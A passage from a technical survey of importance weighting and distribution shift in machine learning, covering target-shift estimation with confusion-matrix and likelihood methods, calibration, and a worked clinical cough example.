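With a weight of 256, the best boundary is at 0.22 when a = 10, at 0.47 when a = 100 and at 0.497 when a = 1,000. Since both examples are already on the correct side, increasing a always reduces the loss, so training keeps making the classifier steeper and the boundary drifts towards the midpoint, where it would be without weights. L2 regularisation and early stopping prevent a from growing without limit, which preserves some of the boundary shift caused by the weight. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters, so it has no such effect.

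With more examples, a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for why weights cannot move this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change which boundary leaves the widest gap.

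Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that weights affect how quickly training approaches this boundary but not which boundary it reaches. For linear classifiers, their bound on the remaining distance shrinks like 1/log(t) after t steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound, so in practice the weights can affect the classifier for a long time. If the data are not separable, the weights have a lasting effect, because some errors are unavoidable and the weights determine which are penalized most heavily. The paper extends the maximum-margin result to certain neural networks, although its experiments use only small generated datasets and a network with five hidden units.

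### When weights have no effect but would still help

The fading of the weights' effect depends on whether the network can separate the particular training sample, not on whether the true classes are separable. Byrd and Lipton tested whether the effect fades because a large network is well-specified, in which case it doesn't need weights and losing their effect does no harm. They flipped 5% of the training labels, which made perfect classification of new images impossible. The network could still fit every training example, wrong labels included, and the weights still had little effect.

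Wang and colleagues prove that error can be much higher when weighting loses its effect. They study two classes that form separate clusters in a space with many more dimensions than there are training examples. One class is rare in training, but both are equally common in deployment. This is target shift, but separable data causes the same problem wherever the weights come from. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5%, because the rare class has little influence on it. In the same setting, weighted training with a different loss can bring the error towards zero as the sample and the number of dimensions grow.

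The new loss decreases polynomially, for instance like 1/m, where m is how far the score lies on the correct side. In the example with two points, the total loss becomes

w / (a(1 − t)) + 1 / (at)

which is smallest at t = 1/(1 + √w). For a weight of 256 the boundary is at 0.06, however steep the classifier becomes, so further training does not cancel the weight.

The theorem requires a weight proportional to the cube of the class imbalance. If one class is ten times rarer in training, the usual importance weight is 10, but the theorem requires about 1,000. This larger weight balances the influence of the two classes during training, but the weighted training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk.

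Wang and colleagues tested the idea on cat and dog photographs with a 10:1 imbalance, and on photographs of celebrities in which some combinations of sex and hair colour were rare. They kept training the networks well after they fitted every example. With weights, the polynomial loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than the standard loss, and raising the weights to a power increased the gain. These experiments show that weighting can improve a network that fits all its training data. The polynomial loss may not be the best choice, since another specialised loss was 2% more accurate on the cats and dogs after extensive tuning.

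More recent research focuses on cases where the weights still have an effect. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) offers a simplified model of early training in overparameterized networks. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how best to weight the loss when retraining only a network's last layer, in the case where that layer has fewer parameters than there are examples and so usually cannot fit them all. The method of Jiao and colleagues, which learns a few features and then fits a weighted classifier to them, may benefit from weighting for a similar reason.

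There are fewer direct tests on covariate shift, because most of these experiments weight classes or known groups. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment and found that the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes. Vo then tested covariate shift by training networks to tell animals from vehicles when the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, differed between training and testing. Weighting brought no clear benefit, but every network, including one trained without any shift, was right only about 50.3% of the time. That is no better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about weighting.

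### Using weights to evaluate and choose models

Weights are still useful for evaluation when they don't affect training, because the weighting identity holds for any fixed model, however it was trained. The evaluation must use held-out examples from the training distribution. A network that classifies every training example correctly has zero training error under any weights, but it will usually misclassify some held-out examples, and the weights determine how much each mistake counts.

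Weighting the held-out errors can change which of the two straight lines an analyst chooses. On held-out data from the training distribution, the unweighted errors are 0.089 for the first line and 0.672 for the second, so an analyst would choose the first. The weighted errors are 0.089 and 0.0056, so the analyst would correctly choose the second. An analyst can also use weighted errors to compare a line with a quadratic, or to choose the penalty λ in kernel ridge regression without first working out B.

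Weighted validation also gives developers a practical way to choose when to stop training or how strong to make the L2 penalty, which Byrd and Lipton left open. These choices matter if weighting affects a network only when training stops early or includes L2 regularisation. Wang and colleagues saved versions of each network during training and kept the one with the best weighted validation accuracy. This gave higher test accuracy than weighted training to the end, for both the standard loss and the polynomial one. The approach still needs enough held-out examples of the kinds that carry large weights.

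## Estimating and correcting target shift from unlabelled data

Under target shift, the weight of an example with label y is Q(y)/P(y). An analyst can estimate P(y) from the training labels and can often estimate Q(y) from the deployment inputs, even though these have no labels.

### Deployment inputs as a mixture

When P(X|Y) is fixed, the deployment inputs are a mixture of the input distributions for the different labels:

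Q(x) = Σ Q(y) · P(x|y), summed over all labels y

The unlabelled inputs provide the left side and the training data provide P(x|y), which leaves only the proportions Q(y) to solve for. In the cough example, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients cough. If half of all patients cough in deployment and q is the new prevalence, then

0.50 = 0.80 · q + 0.20 · (1 − q)

and q = 0.50. The prevalence has risen from 10% to 50%, so the weight is 0.50/0.10 = 5 for ill patients and 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 for healthy ones. Bayes' rule with the new prevalence gives a coughing patient a probability of illness of 0.80, up from 0.308, and a patient without a cough a probability of 0.20, up from 0.027. If every error has a loss of 1, the clinic should now call coughing patients ill instead of calling everyone healthy.

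The share of patients who cough equals the prevalence here only by coincidence. When half of the patients are ill, there are as many healthy patients who cough as ill patients who don't. In training, 26% of patients coughed but only 10% were ill.

The calculation works only if different label proportions always produce different input distributions, which is the injectivity condition. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, express it as linear independence, meaning that no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose the clinic also sees patients with colds, half of whom cough. A hundred of them produce as many coughs as a mix of 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, so no method can use coughs alone to distinguish the colds from the mix, even with unlimited data. Recording fever as well would help if patients with colds have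 a combination of symptoms that no mix of ill and healthy patients has.

### The confusion-matrix estimator

An X-ray has far too many pixels for anyone to estimate P(x|y) directly. Lipton and colleagues therefore replace each input with the prediction ŷ = f(x) of an existing classifier. The prediction depends on the true label only through the input, so if P(X|Y) is fixed, the rate at which each class receives each prediction is fixed too:

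Q(ŷ|y) = P(ŷ|y)

Averaging over the labels gives the share of deployment inputs that receive each prediction:

Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ|y) · Q(y) = Σ P(ŷ, y) · w(y)

The second form follows because w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). With k classes there are k possible predictions, and so k equations for the k unknown weights. In matrix notation,

μ = C · w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ · μ

Here μ lists the share of each prediction in deployment. C is the confusion matrix, which records how often each combination of prediction and true label occurs in held-out training data. If the classifier predicts "ill" for patients who cough, the equations are

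0.50 = 0.08 · w(ill) + 0.18 · w(healthy)

0.50 = 0.02 · w(ill) + 0.72 · w(healthy)

and the solution is again 5 and 0.56.

The clinic can use the same method to answer its question about pneumonia. Suppose the model flags half of the patients who have pneumonia and 0.05% of those who don't. At the original prevalence of 0.1%, it flags about 0.1% of patients, as it did in the first few months. If it flags 5% in January, the equation 0.05 = 0.5 · q + 0.0005 · (1 − q) gives a prevalence q of 9.9%. With these invented rates, the prevalence is about twice the 5% that the model flags.

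The estimator requires a fixed P(X|Y), training examples of every class that occurs in deployment, and an invertible confusion matrix. If P(X|Y) has changed, for instance because of wildfire smoke, the estimated weights can be badly wrong. If the matrix is invertible, the equations have only one solution. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the classifier predicts "ill" at different rates for ill and healthy patients.

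An inaccurate classifier can still be used to estimate prevalence. Calling coughing patients ill has an error rate of 20% in training, twice that of calling everyone healthy, but its predictions can be corrected to give the right prevalence. A classifier that calls everyone healthy can't be used this way, because ill and healthy patients get the same prediction. Epidemiologists described a similar correction for imperfect screening tests in 1966.

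Lipton and colleagues also bound the error of the estimated weights ŵ. For n labelled training examples and m unlabelled deployment inputs, if n is large enough, then with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log(n)/n + k · log(m)/m)

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. For a perfect classifier, σ is the frequency of the rarest class, or 0.10 in the cough example. For the cough rule it is 0.073. The bound does not depend on the number of input features, whereas weighting by inputs becomes much harder as more features shift.

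### The likelihood method

An older approach uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its final predictions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, were concerned with cases such as case-control studies, where the proportions of ill and healthy people in the sample differ from those in the population. Their method chooses the label proportions that make the deployment inputs most likely. By Bayes' rule, P(x|y) = P(y|x) · P(x)/P(y), and P(x) does not depend on the proportions, so the quantity to maximise is

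Σ log [ Σ q(y) · P(y|x) / P(y) ]

where the outer sum is over the deployment inputs and the inner sum is over the labels. The method never has to estimate P(x|y), because the classifier already supplies P(y|x).

Saerens and colleagues find the maximum with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from the training proportions and repeats two steps:

1. Adjust each patient's probabilities to the current proportions, by multiplying the probability of each label by q(y)/P(y) and rescaling so that they sum to 1.
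2. Average the adjusted probabilities over all deployment patients to get new proportions.

In the cough example, the first average is 0.5 × 0.308 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.17. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would stop there. But if 17% of patients are ill, a coughing patient's probability of illness is higher than 0.308, and adjusting for this raises the average to 0.25. Later rounds give 0.32 and 0.38, and after ten rounds the estimate is 0.49, close to the true 0.50. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that the likelihood is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum.

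### Why calibration matters

The likelihood method treats the classifier's probabilities as correct, but it only needs them to be calibrated. This means that among all inputs given the same list of probabilities, each label's frequency equals its predicted probability. Neural networks are often overconfident, which violates this condition.

Suppose a model gives coughing patients a probability of illness of 0.50 when the correct value is 0.308, but is right about everyone else. Even if deployment is identical to training, with 26% of patients coughing, the likelihood method will estimate a prevalence of 25% instead of the true 10%, which the clinic would mistake for an outbreak.

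Alexandari and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from the model's average predictions on held-out training data instead of the true label frequencies. Here that average is 0.15. Without a shift, the method now also returns 0.15, so both weights are 1 and the predictions don't change. This only partly fixes the problem. If half of the patients cough, the adjusted probability of illness for a coughing patient is 0.84, compared with 0.93 if the analyst starts from the true frequencies and 0.80 if the model is calibrated.

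The fuller remedy is to recalibrate the model on held-out training data. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the network's scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. This reduces overconfidence, but Alexandari and colleagues found that it often left the average prediction for a class well above or below the class's true frequency. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a separate constant to each class's score. Vector scaling gives each class both its own constant and its own multiplier.

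They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew the deployment proportions at random, with a setting that makes them very unequal, and measured the squared error of the estimated weights. The table gives the median error, multiplied by 1,000, with 8,000 held-out examples and 8,000 deployment inputs. The confusion-matrix column is for a version that uses the classifier's probabilities.

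| Calibration | Likelihood | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 0.20 | 1.03 |

The likelihood method's error is almost nine times the confusion-matrix method's error without calibration, and about a fifth of it with the constants for each class. However, on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, a variant of the confusion-matrix method called RLLS, which pulls the weights towards 1, was more accurate than the likelihood method when the shift was mild and the samples were largest. With bias-corrected calibration for both, the error was 0.073 for RLLS and 0.088 for the likelihood method.

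### How the two estimators are related

Garg and colleagues show that a confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration. Using one amounts to replacing the individual probabilities of everyone the classifier predicts is "ill" with the share of such patients who were ill in training. These new probabilities are calibrated, but a patient with an original probability of 0.51 gets the same new probability as one with 0.99.

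When Garg and colleagues ran the likelihood method on these coarse probabilities, it performed about as well as the confusion-matrix estimator. With finer calibration, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that estimator's, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes from keeping the finer probabilities rather than from maximising a likelihood. The cough example has only two kinds of patient, so the probabilities can't be any finer, and both methods give 50%.

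Garg and colleagues also bound the likelihood method's error by the sum of two terms. One shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of unlabelled deployment inputs. The other is proportional to the calibration error, and collecting more inputs does not reduce it. Both terms grow when the classifier separates the classes poorly. For example, a model that gives every patient a 10% probability of illness is perfectly calibrated if 10% of the training patients are ill, but it cannot reveal a change in prevalence. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated classifier, the likelihood method needs an invertible confusion matrix, as the older estimator does, provided the matrix is built from predicted probabilities.

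Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, try to weaken the calibration requirement. Their method, LEIP, starts by counting the predicted labels of the inputs the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the rest in order of decreasing confidence, adjusting each input's probabilities to the current count and adding its most probable label to the count. A final pass adjusts every input's probabilities to the resulting proportions and counts the labels again. The method needs only the most probable label to be right after each adjustment, so the probabilities themselves can be inaccurate.

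On CIFAR-10 with a strong shift, 2,500 held-out examples and bias-corrected calibration, LEIP's mean squared error (again multiplied by 1,000) was 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the likelihood method and 4.7 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS had the lowest error at 5.3, compared with 12.6 for LEIP and 14.1 for the likelihood method.

LEIP also needs an accurate classifier, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere acknowledge. In the cough example, the most probable label is "healthy" for every patient, with or without a cough, so the initial count contains no ill patients. Every later adjustment multiplies the probability of illness by zero, so LEIP estimates a prevalence of 0% when the true figure is 50%. It is better suited to tasks such as recognising digits, where the correct label is clear for most inputs, than to diagnosis from weak symptoms.

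### Continuous labels

A confusion matrix needs a limited number of classes, so it does not directly apply to a label such as blood pressure. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* extends kernel mean matching to target shift, and this version can handle continuous labels. The weight is now a function β(y) of the label alone, chosen to minimise

‖ (1/n) Σ β(yᵢ) · M(yᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

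where Φ(x) is again the list of features that describes an input and M(y) is the average of Φ(x) among training examples with label y. Few examples share exactly the same blood pressure, so the method estimates M(y) by kernel regression, which also draws on examples with similar labels.

The injectivity condition still applies, and noisier inputs make the label distribution harder to recover. If a device measures blood pressure with large errors, a narrow peak in the true distribution may barely show in the readings.

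Kernel matching is also limited by computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of examples. Lipton and colleagues could run it on at most about 8,000 handwritten digits and could not run it on CIFAR-10. On the digits, the confusion-matrix estimator's error also fell faster than kernel matching's as the sample grew. For classification, then, kernel matching has few advantages over the newer methods.

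### Adjusting the predictions or retraining the model

With estimated weights, an analyst can correct the classifier's probabilities without changing the classifier:

Q(y|x) = w(y) · P(y|x) / Σ w(y′) · P(y′|x), summed over all labels y′

For a coughing patient, this gives 5 × 0.308 / (5 × 0.308 + 0.56 × 0.692) = 0.80, as before. The alternative is to retrain the model with the weights, which gives the same answer in this example because the weights turn the 8% of training patients who are ill and cough into 40%, and the 18% who are healthy and cough into 10%.

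Retraining does not need calibrated probabilities if the weights come from a confusion matrix. It can also improve a misspecified model, but it uses data less efficiently. The mean squared weight here is 0.10 × 5² + 0.90 × 0.56² = 2.78, so the effective sample size is 36% of the original. Byrd and Lipton also found that the effect of the weights can fade during training if a network fits every training example. Lipton and colleagues reported better predictions after weighted retraining on CIFAR-10, but they trained a small network for only ten passes through the data, so the effect would have had little time to fade.

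Adjustment avoids these problems, and Alexandari and colleagues chose it partly because of Byrd and Lipton's results. They tested it on retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Healthy retinas made up 73% of the original images and 50% of those in the simulated deployment. Adjustment raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with bias-corrected calibration and by 2.2 points without calibration. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, adjustment can reduce accuracy even when the original model predicts well and the estimated weights are right.

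Zhang, Batista and Kanhere are more sceptical, concluding that current ways of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective. When the shift was extreme, adjustment raised accuracy slightly but greatly reduced average recall, the share of each class that the classifier identifies correctly, averaged over the classes. At milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed.

The adjusted probabilities can still be correct even when recall falls. Suppose the prevalence in the cough example falls to 1%. Only 4% of coughing patients are then ill, and calling everyone healthy makes the fewest errors. That rule has an average recall of 50%, compared with 80% for calling coughing patients ill. A clinic that cares more about missed cases than false alarms should keep the adjusted probabilities and change the losses it assigns to errors. If a missed case has 50 times the loss of a false alarm, the clinic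 should still call coughing patients ill.

### Missing classes, weak classifiers and small samples

None of these methods can detect a class that is absent from the training data. Suppose a new virus infects 20% of patients and makes all of them cough, while 10% have the original disease and 70% are healthy. Then 42% of patients cough, and the estimator attributes the extra coughing to the original disease, giving it a prevalence of 37% instead of 10%.

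If a class is present in training but rare, the classifier may never predict it, which makes the confusion matrix singular. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the average predicted probabilities instead of the predicted labels. In the cough example, a model that labels everyone healthy still gives ill patients an average probability of illness of 0.252 and healthy patients 0.083. The average in deployment is 0.167, halfway between the two, so the prevalence is 50%. If the probabilities don't separate the classes either, the analyst can merge some classes and estimate the frequencies of the rest.

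A nearly singular matrix is more dangerous because it still gives an answer, which may be mostly noise. With 1,000 deployment patients, the share who cough has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by the difference between the two cough rates, 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the prevalence. If 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy patients coughed, the standard error would be 16 points. Lipton and colleagues' algorithm therefore leaves all weights at 1 if the smallest singular value of C is below a threshold. They also suggest comparing several classifiers and choosing the one for which this value is largest.

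The training sample also adds error. If it has 1,000 patients of whom only 100 are ill, the cough rate among ill patients is uncertain, and the standard error of the prevalence estimate rises from 2.6 to 4.4 percentage points. With 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, the standard error would be 3.4 points. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers from each class if the analyst can choose whom to label and does not know which way the proportions will shift.

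Small samples can also produce negative weights. If only 15% of a small group of deployment patients happen to cough, the estimated prevalence is (0.15 − 0.20)/0.60, or about −8%. Training with a negative weight would reward the model for misclassifying ill patients, so Lipton and colleagues set such weights to zero.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, keep the negative values because setting them to zero would introduce a bias. They consider label proportions that change continually, as when a wildlife camera records different species in different seasons. Only a few unlabelled inputs arrive in each round, so the estimates are very noisy, but without clipping they are right on average if the labelled sample is large. With negative values, the estimated risk may no longer be convex, which normally makes optimisation harder. But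 its average over possible samples is convex, and this is enough to bound the excess risk of their method, which updates the model gradually. Over T rounds, the total expected excess risk, compared with the best model for each round, grows at most like V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the label proportions. If V grows more slowly than T, the average excess risk per round therefore tends to zero.

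### Confidence regions for the weights

Uncertainty in the weights carries over to anything calculated from them. One example is a prediction set, a list of labels meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that target shift can make standard prediction sets miss the true label too often. They restore the guarantee by weighting the examples used to set the threshold for including a label. The guarantee is exact if the weights are known, but holds only in the limit of large samples if they are estimated. In their test on wine-quality data, coverage was slightly worse with estimated weights than with exact ones.

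Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, found that the sets contained the true label less than 90% of the time when the labelled and unlabelled samples had only 100 examples each, even though the weight estimates were right on average. Instead of a single estimate, they calculate a region that contains the true weights with a chosen probability. They first find a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and for each share of predictions in deployment. A set of non-negative weights belongs to the region if it satisfies

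C_upper · w ≥ μ_lower and C_lower · w ≤ μ_upper

for every prediction, where the subscripts refer to the ends of the intervals. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. This takes 0.05 seconds for 100 classes and 1.7 seconds for 500.

For the cough rule, with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled patients and approximate intervals, the estimated weight for ill patients is 5, but the 95% region allows anything from about 2.9 to 8.8. This range is cautious because it allows for worst-case errors in all the entries at once. Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method, which applied interval arithmetic to the steps of solving the equations.

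To build a prediction set, Li and colleagues use the most cautious threshold that any weights in the confidence region would give. This guarantees coverage in samples of any size, but it makes the sets larger and still requires exact target shift. They tested the method on driving photographs, with Singapore as the training data and Boston as the deployment data. Even the true label ratios gave less than 90% coverage, so P(X|Y) had probably changed between the cities. The sets based on confidence regions did reach 90%, but only because the regions were wide enough to compensate for some of this change as well. This accidental protection weakens with more data, because the regions shrink.

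## Correcting for the wrong shift, or for two shifts at once

The corrections for covariate shift and target shift both return an answer whether or not their assumptions hold. Suppose again that the clinic trained its model when 10% of patients were ill and 26% coughed, and that half of its patients now cough. At least three events could have caused this increase. Local doctors may be referring more people with coughs, which is covariate shift. There may be an outbreak, which is target shift. Or wildfire smoke may have raised the cough rate among healthy patients from 20% to 46.7% while the prevalence stayed at 10%, which is conditional shift.

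| | Referrals | Outbreak | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All patients who are ill | 17% | 50% | 10% |
| Coughing patients who are ill | 31% | 80% | 16% |
| Other patients who are ill | 3% | 20% | 4% |
| Error rate if the clinic calls everyone healthy | 17% | 50% | 10% |
| Error rate if it calls coughing patients ill | 36% | 20% | 44% |

In all three cases, an analyst who assumes covariate shift will calculate the "Referrals" column, and one who assumes target shift will calculate the "Outbreak" column. Both use the same training data and the same 50% each time, so neither result can depend on what really happened. Data from more unlabelled patients would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

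If every error has a loss of 1, the covariate-shift analyst calls everyone healthy and the target-shift analyst calls coughing patients ill. In the smoke, the target-shift correction therefore raises the error rate from 10% to 44%. Weighted validation does not reveal this, because with target-shift weights it estimates the rule's error at 20% in all three cases. The covariate-shift analyst happens to make the right decision in the smoke, but still estimates coughing patients' probability of illness at about twice its true value.

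### When the inputs can refute target shift

Under target shift, the distribution of deployment inputs must be a mixture of the training input distributions for the different labels. A single yes-or-no input rarely rules out such a mixture, but richer inputs can. Suppose the clinic also records how severe each cough is, and the smoke causes only mild ones.

| | No cough | Mild cough | Severe cough |
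|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients in training | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Healthy patients in training | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| All patients in the outbreak | 50% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| All patients in the smoke | 50% | 40.5% | 9.5% |

In the outbreak case, a prevalence of 50% explains all three shares. In the smoke case, the share of patients with no cough implies a prevalence of 50%, but the share with a severe cough implies 10%. No single prevalence fits both, so the analyst can reject target shift without seeing any new diagnoses.

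Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They reduce each input to a score, such as a classifier's estimated probability of illness, and look for the mixture of the two training score distributions that comes closest to the deployment scores. The test statistic is the remaining distance:

T = smallest distance between p · F(ill) + (1 − p) · F(healthy) and F(deployment), over all p from 0 to 1

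Each F is a cumulative distribution of scores, and the distance can be the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Some gap will appear by chance even under target shift. To estimate how large that gap is likely to be, the analyst simulates many labelled and unlabelled samples from smoothed versions of the training distributions, using the estimated prevalence, and calculates T for each simulation. If the real T exceeds nearly all the simulated values, the analyst rejects the hypothesis of target shift.

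Failing to reject target shift proves little, because some violations still leave the inputs looking exactly like a mixture of the training inputs for positive and negative cases. In one of Vaz and colleagues' simulations, the training scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for negative cases and on 2 for positive ones. The prevalence then rises from 20% to 60%, and the centre for negative cases moves. The test usually detects the move, but not if the new centre is 2, because all the deployment scores then look positive and a prevalence of 100% fits them perfectly. The clinic would have the same problem if four in nine healthy patients caught a harmless virus with exactly the symptoms of the disease. The prevalence of the disease would still be 10%, but however many symptoms the clinic recorded, they would match an outbreak with a prevalence of 50%.

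Covariate shift is even harder to refute because it allows any distribution of inputs that overlaps with the training data. Rejecting target shift therefore does not confirm covariate shift. In the smoke example, both assumptions are false.

Several tests with similar names have a different purpose. Lipton and colleagues compare the distributions of a classifier's predictions in training and deployment, and if these differ, they conclude that the label proportions have changed. This conclusion depends on their assumption of target shift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states the same condition for its own test, in which a change in the inputs indicates a change in P(Y) if P(X|Y) is fixed. With enough patients, a test of this kind would report a change in prevalence in all three of the clinic's cases, including the smoke case, where the prevalence is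 still 10%.

### Experiments with the wrong correction

González and colleagues tested methods on shifts they were not designed for. The task was to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500 Amazon reviews of books and electronics, with the star rating as the label. Each method relied on a logistic regression trained on the words of 5,000 labelled reviews.

Three of their six methods represent the main approaches. Averaging the classifier's probabilities gives the correct share under covariate shift if the probabilities are accurate. The confusion-matrix and likelihood methods assume target shift. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated share in percentage points.

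| Change between training and deployment | Average probability | Confusion matrix | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share changes by 50 points | 16 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Share of book reviews rises by 50 points; positive share stays at 50% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Share of book reviews rises by 50 points; positive share rises from 50% to 75% | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Electronics only to books only; positive share stays at 50% | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
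| Electronics only to books only; positive share rises from 50% to 75% | 21.3 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

A moderate change in the mix of products added little error to the likelihood method's estimate of the positive share. After a complete change from electronics to books, the estimate was wrong by 20 points, showing a large shift in opinion when the true share was still 50%. When the share did rise to 75%, none of the three methods did much better than keeping the old figure, which would have been wrong by 25 points. Training data from electronics alone contains few of the words that people use to praise a novel, so the classifier's probabilities are unreliable for books, and averaging them no longer works well even though the shift resembles covariate shift.

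In another experiment, González and colleagues changed the positive share only by adding or removing positive book reviews. This changed the mix of products among positive reviews but not among negative ones. They call this local covariate shift, though it also counts as generalised target shift because P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change. The methods that assume target shift became less accurate, while simple counting and averaging became more accurate, but only by coincidence. When positive reviews were rare, for instance, counting tended to overestimate their share, but most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, which the classifier more often mistook for negative, and this reduced the overestimate.

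They also moved the star rating at which a review counts as positive. When this cut-off rises from two stars to five, the positive share in their balanced data falls from 80% to 20%, though the texts stay the same. Every method became less accurate as the cut-offs moved apart. This is unavoidable, because an estimator given only the texts cannot detect that the cut-off has moved.

The study covers one source of text and one type of classifier, and it evaluates estimated proportions rather than the accuracy of individual predictions. But it shows that the best method under target shift can be the worst under another shift. González and colleagues know of no general, reliable way to identify which kind of shift has occurred.

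### Two shifts that multiply

Real events often change several things at once. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023, *RLSbench*). Researchers have therefore looked for assumptions that allow more than one change but keep something fixed.

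One of these is factorisable joint shift, which He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, proposed for data with sampling biases in both inputs and labels. The importance weight is a product, as it was for the sample selected by both cough and disease:

Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

The Amazon experiment that changed both the mix of products and the share of positive reviews comes close to this form. Each review's weight is a factor for its product category, which is usually clear from the text, multiplied by a factor for its label.

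Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, shows that every factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a target shift followed by a covariate shift, an observation he credits to Dong and colleagues. At the clinic, an outbreak might raise the prevalence to 25%, so that 35% of patients cough. If doctors then refer more people with coughs, that share could rise to 50%. Of the coughing patients, 57% would then be ill, but assuming only a covariate shift would give an estimate of 31%, and assuming only a target shift would give 80%.

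With two labels, the assumption has a simple meaning. The odds of illness change by the same factor k for every input:

deployment odds of illness given x = k · training odds of illness given x

where k = v(ill)/v(healthy). Covariate shift means that k = 1. In the outbreak that raises the prevalence to 50%, k = 9, and in the combined example k = 3. The smoke does not fit this pattern, because it multiplies the odds by 0.43 for coughing patients and by 1.5 for the others.

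This assumption leaves only one unknown number, k, but it cannot be determined from the unlabelled inputs. When half of the patients cough, k = 1 gives a prevalence of 17%, k = 3 gives 32% and k = 9 gives 50%, and any other positive k also fits. Joint importance aligning, a method proposed by He and colleagues, estimates both functions, and they tested it on synthetic data. Because the inputs do not determine k, Tasche advised caution in his earlier analysis about using the method without deployment labels.

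Knowing the deployment prevalence would determine k. If the clinic learned from a survey that 32% of its patients are ill, but not which ones, k would have to be 3. Tasche describes this as a separate problem, in which the analyst knows Q(X) and Q(Y) but not how they are related. With two labels, the problem has a unique solution. For the general case, he gives a procedure that alternates between adjusting u and v, but he has no proof that it converges.

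Without such information, the analyst can constrain u(x) to average 1 among training examples of each label, so that the covariate step doesn't change the label proportions. Then v(y) = Q(y)/P(y), and P(x|y) changes by the same factor u(x) for every label. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) makes this assumption and calls it general conditional shift.

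Tasche shows that the likelihood algorithm for target shift also solves this constrained problem if it converges and some technical conditions hold. The algorithm first finds the label proportions that bring the mixture as close as possible to the deployment inputs, and u(x) then accounts for the remaining mismatch. The estimated P(Y|X) is the same as under pure target shift, so a poor fit to the inputs does not harm the predictions if the constraint holds.

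However, the fit is not evidence that the constraint holds. With the three levels of cough, the likelihood method estimates a prevalence of 35% in the smoke, although the true prevalence is still 10%. Adding the function u(x) then makes the model match all three input shares exactly, and u(x) averages 1 among both ill and healthy patients, as the constraint requires. The constraint also fails in the combination of outbreak and referrals, because the new referrals include more ill patients than the old population did. There the likelihood method estimates 50% instead of 32%.

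Continuous labels make the problem worse. In an example by Tasche, the label can be any number but the input has only two values, one of which rises in frequency from about 16% to 40%. He ran the likelihood algorithm from three starting points. Each run matched the 40% to within about 0.01 percentage points, but the runs gave three clearly different label distributions, because two input values are far too few to determine a whole label distribution. The covariate-shift assumption gave a fourth.

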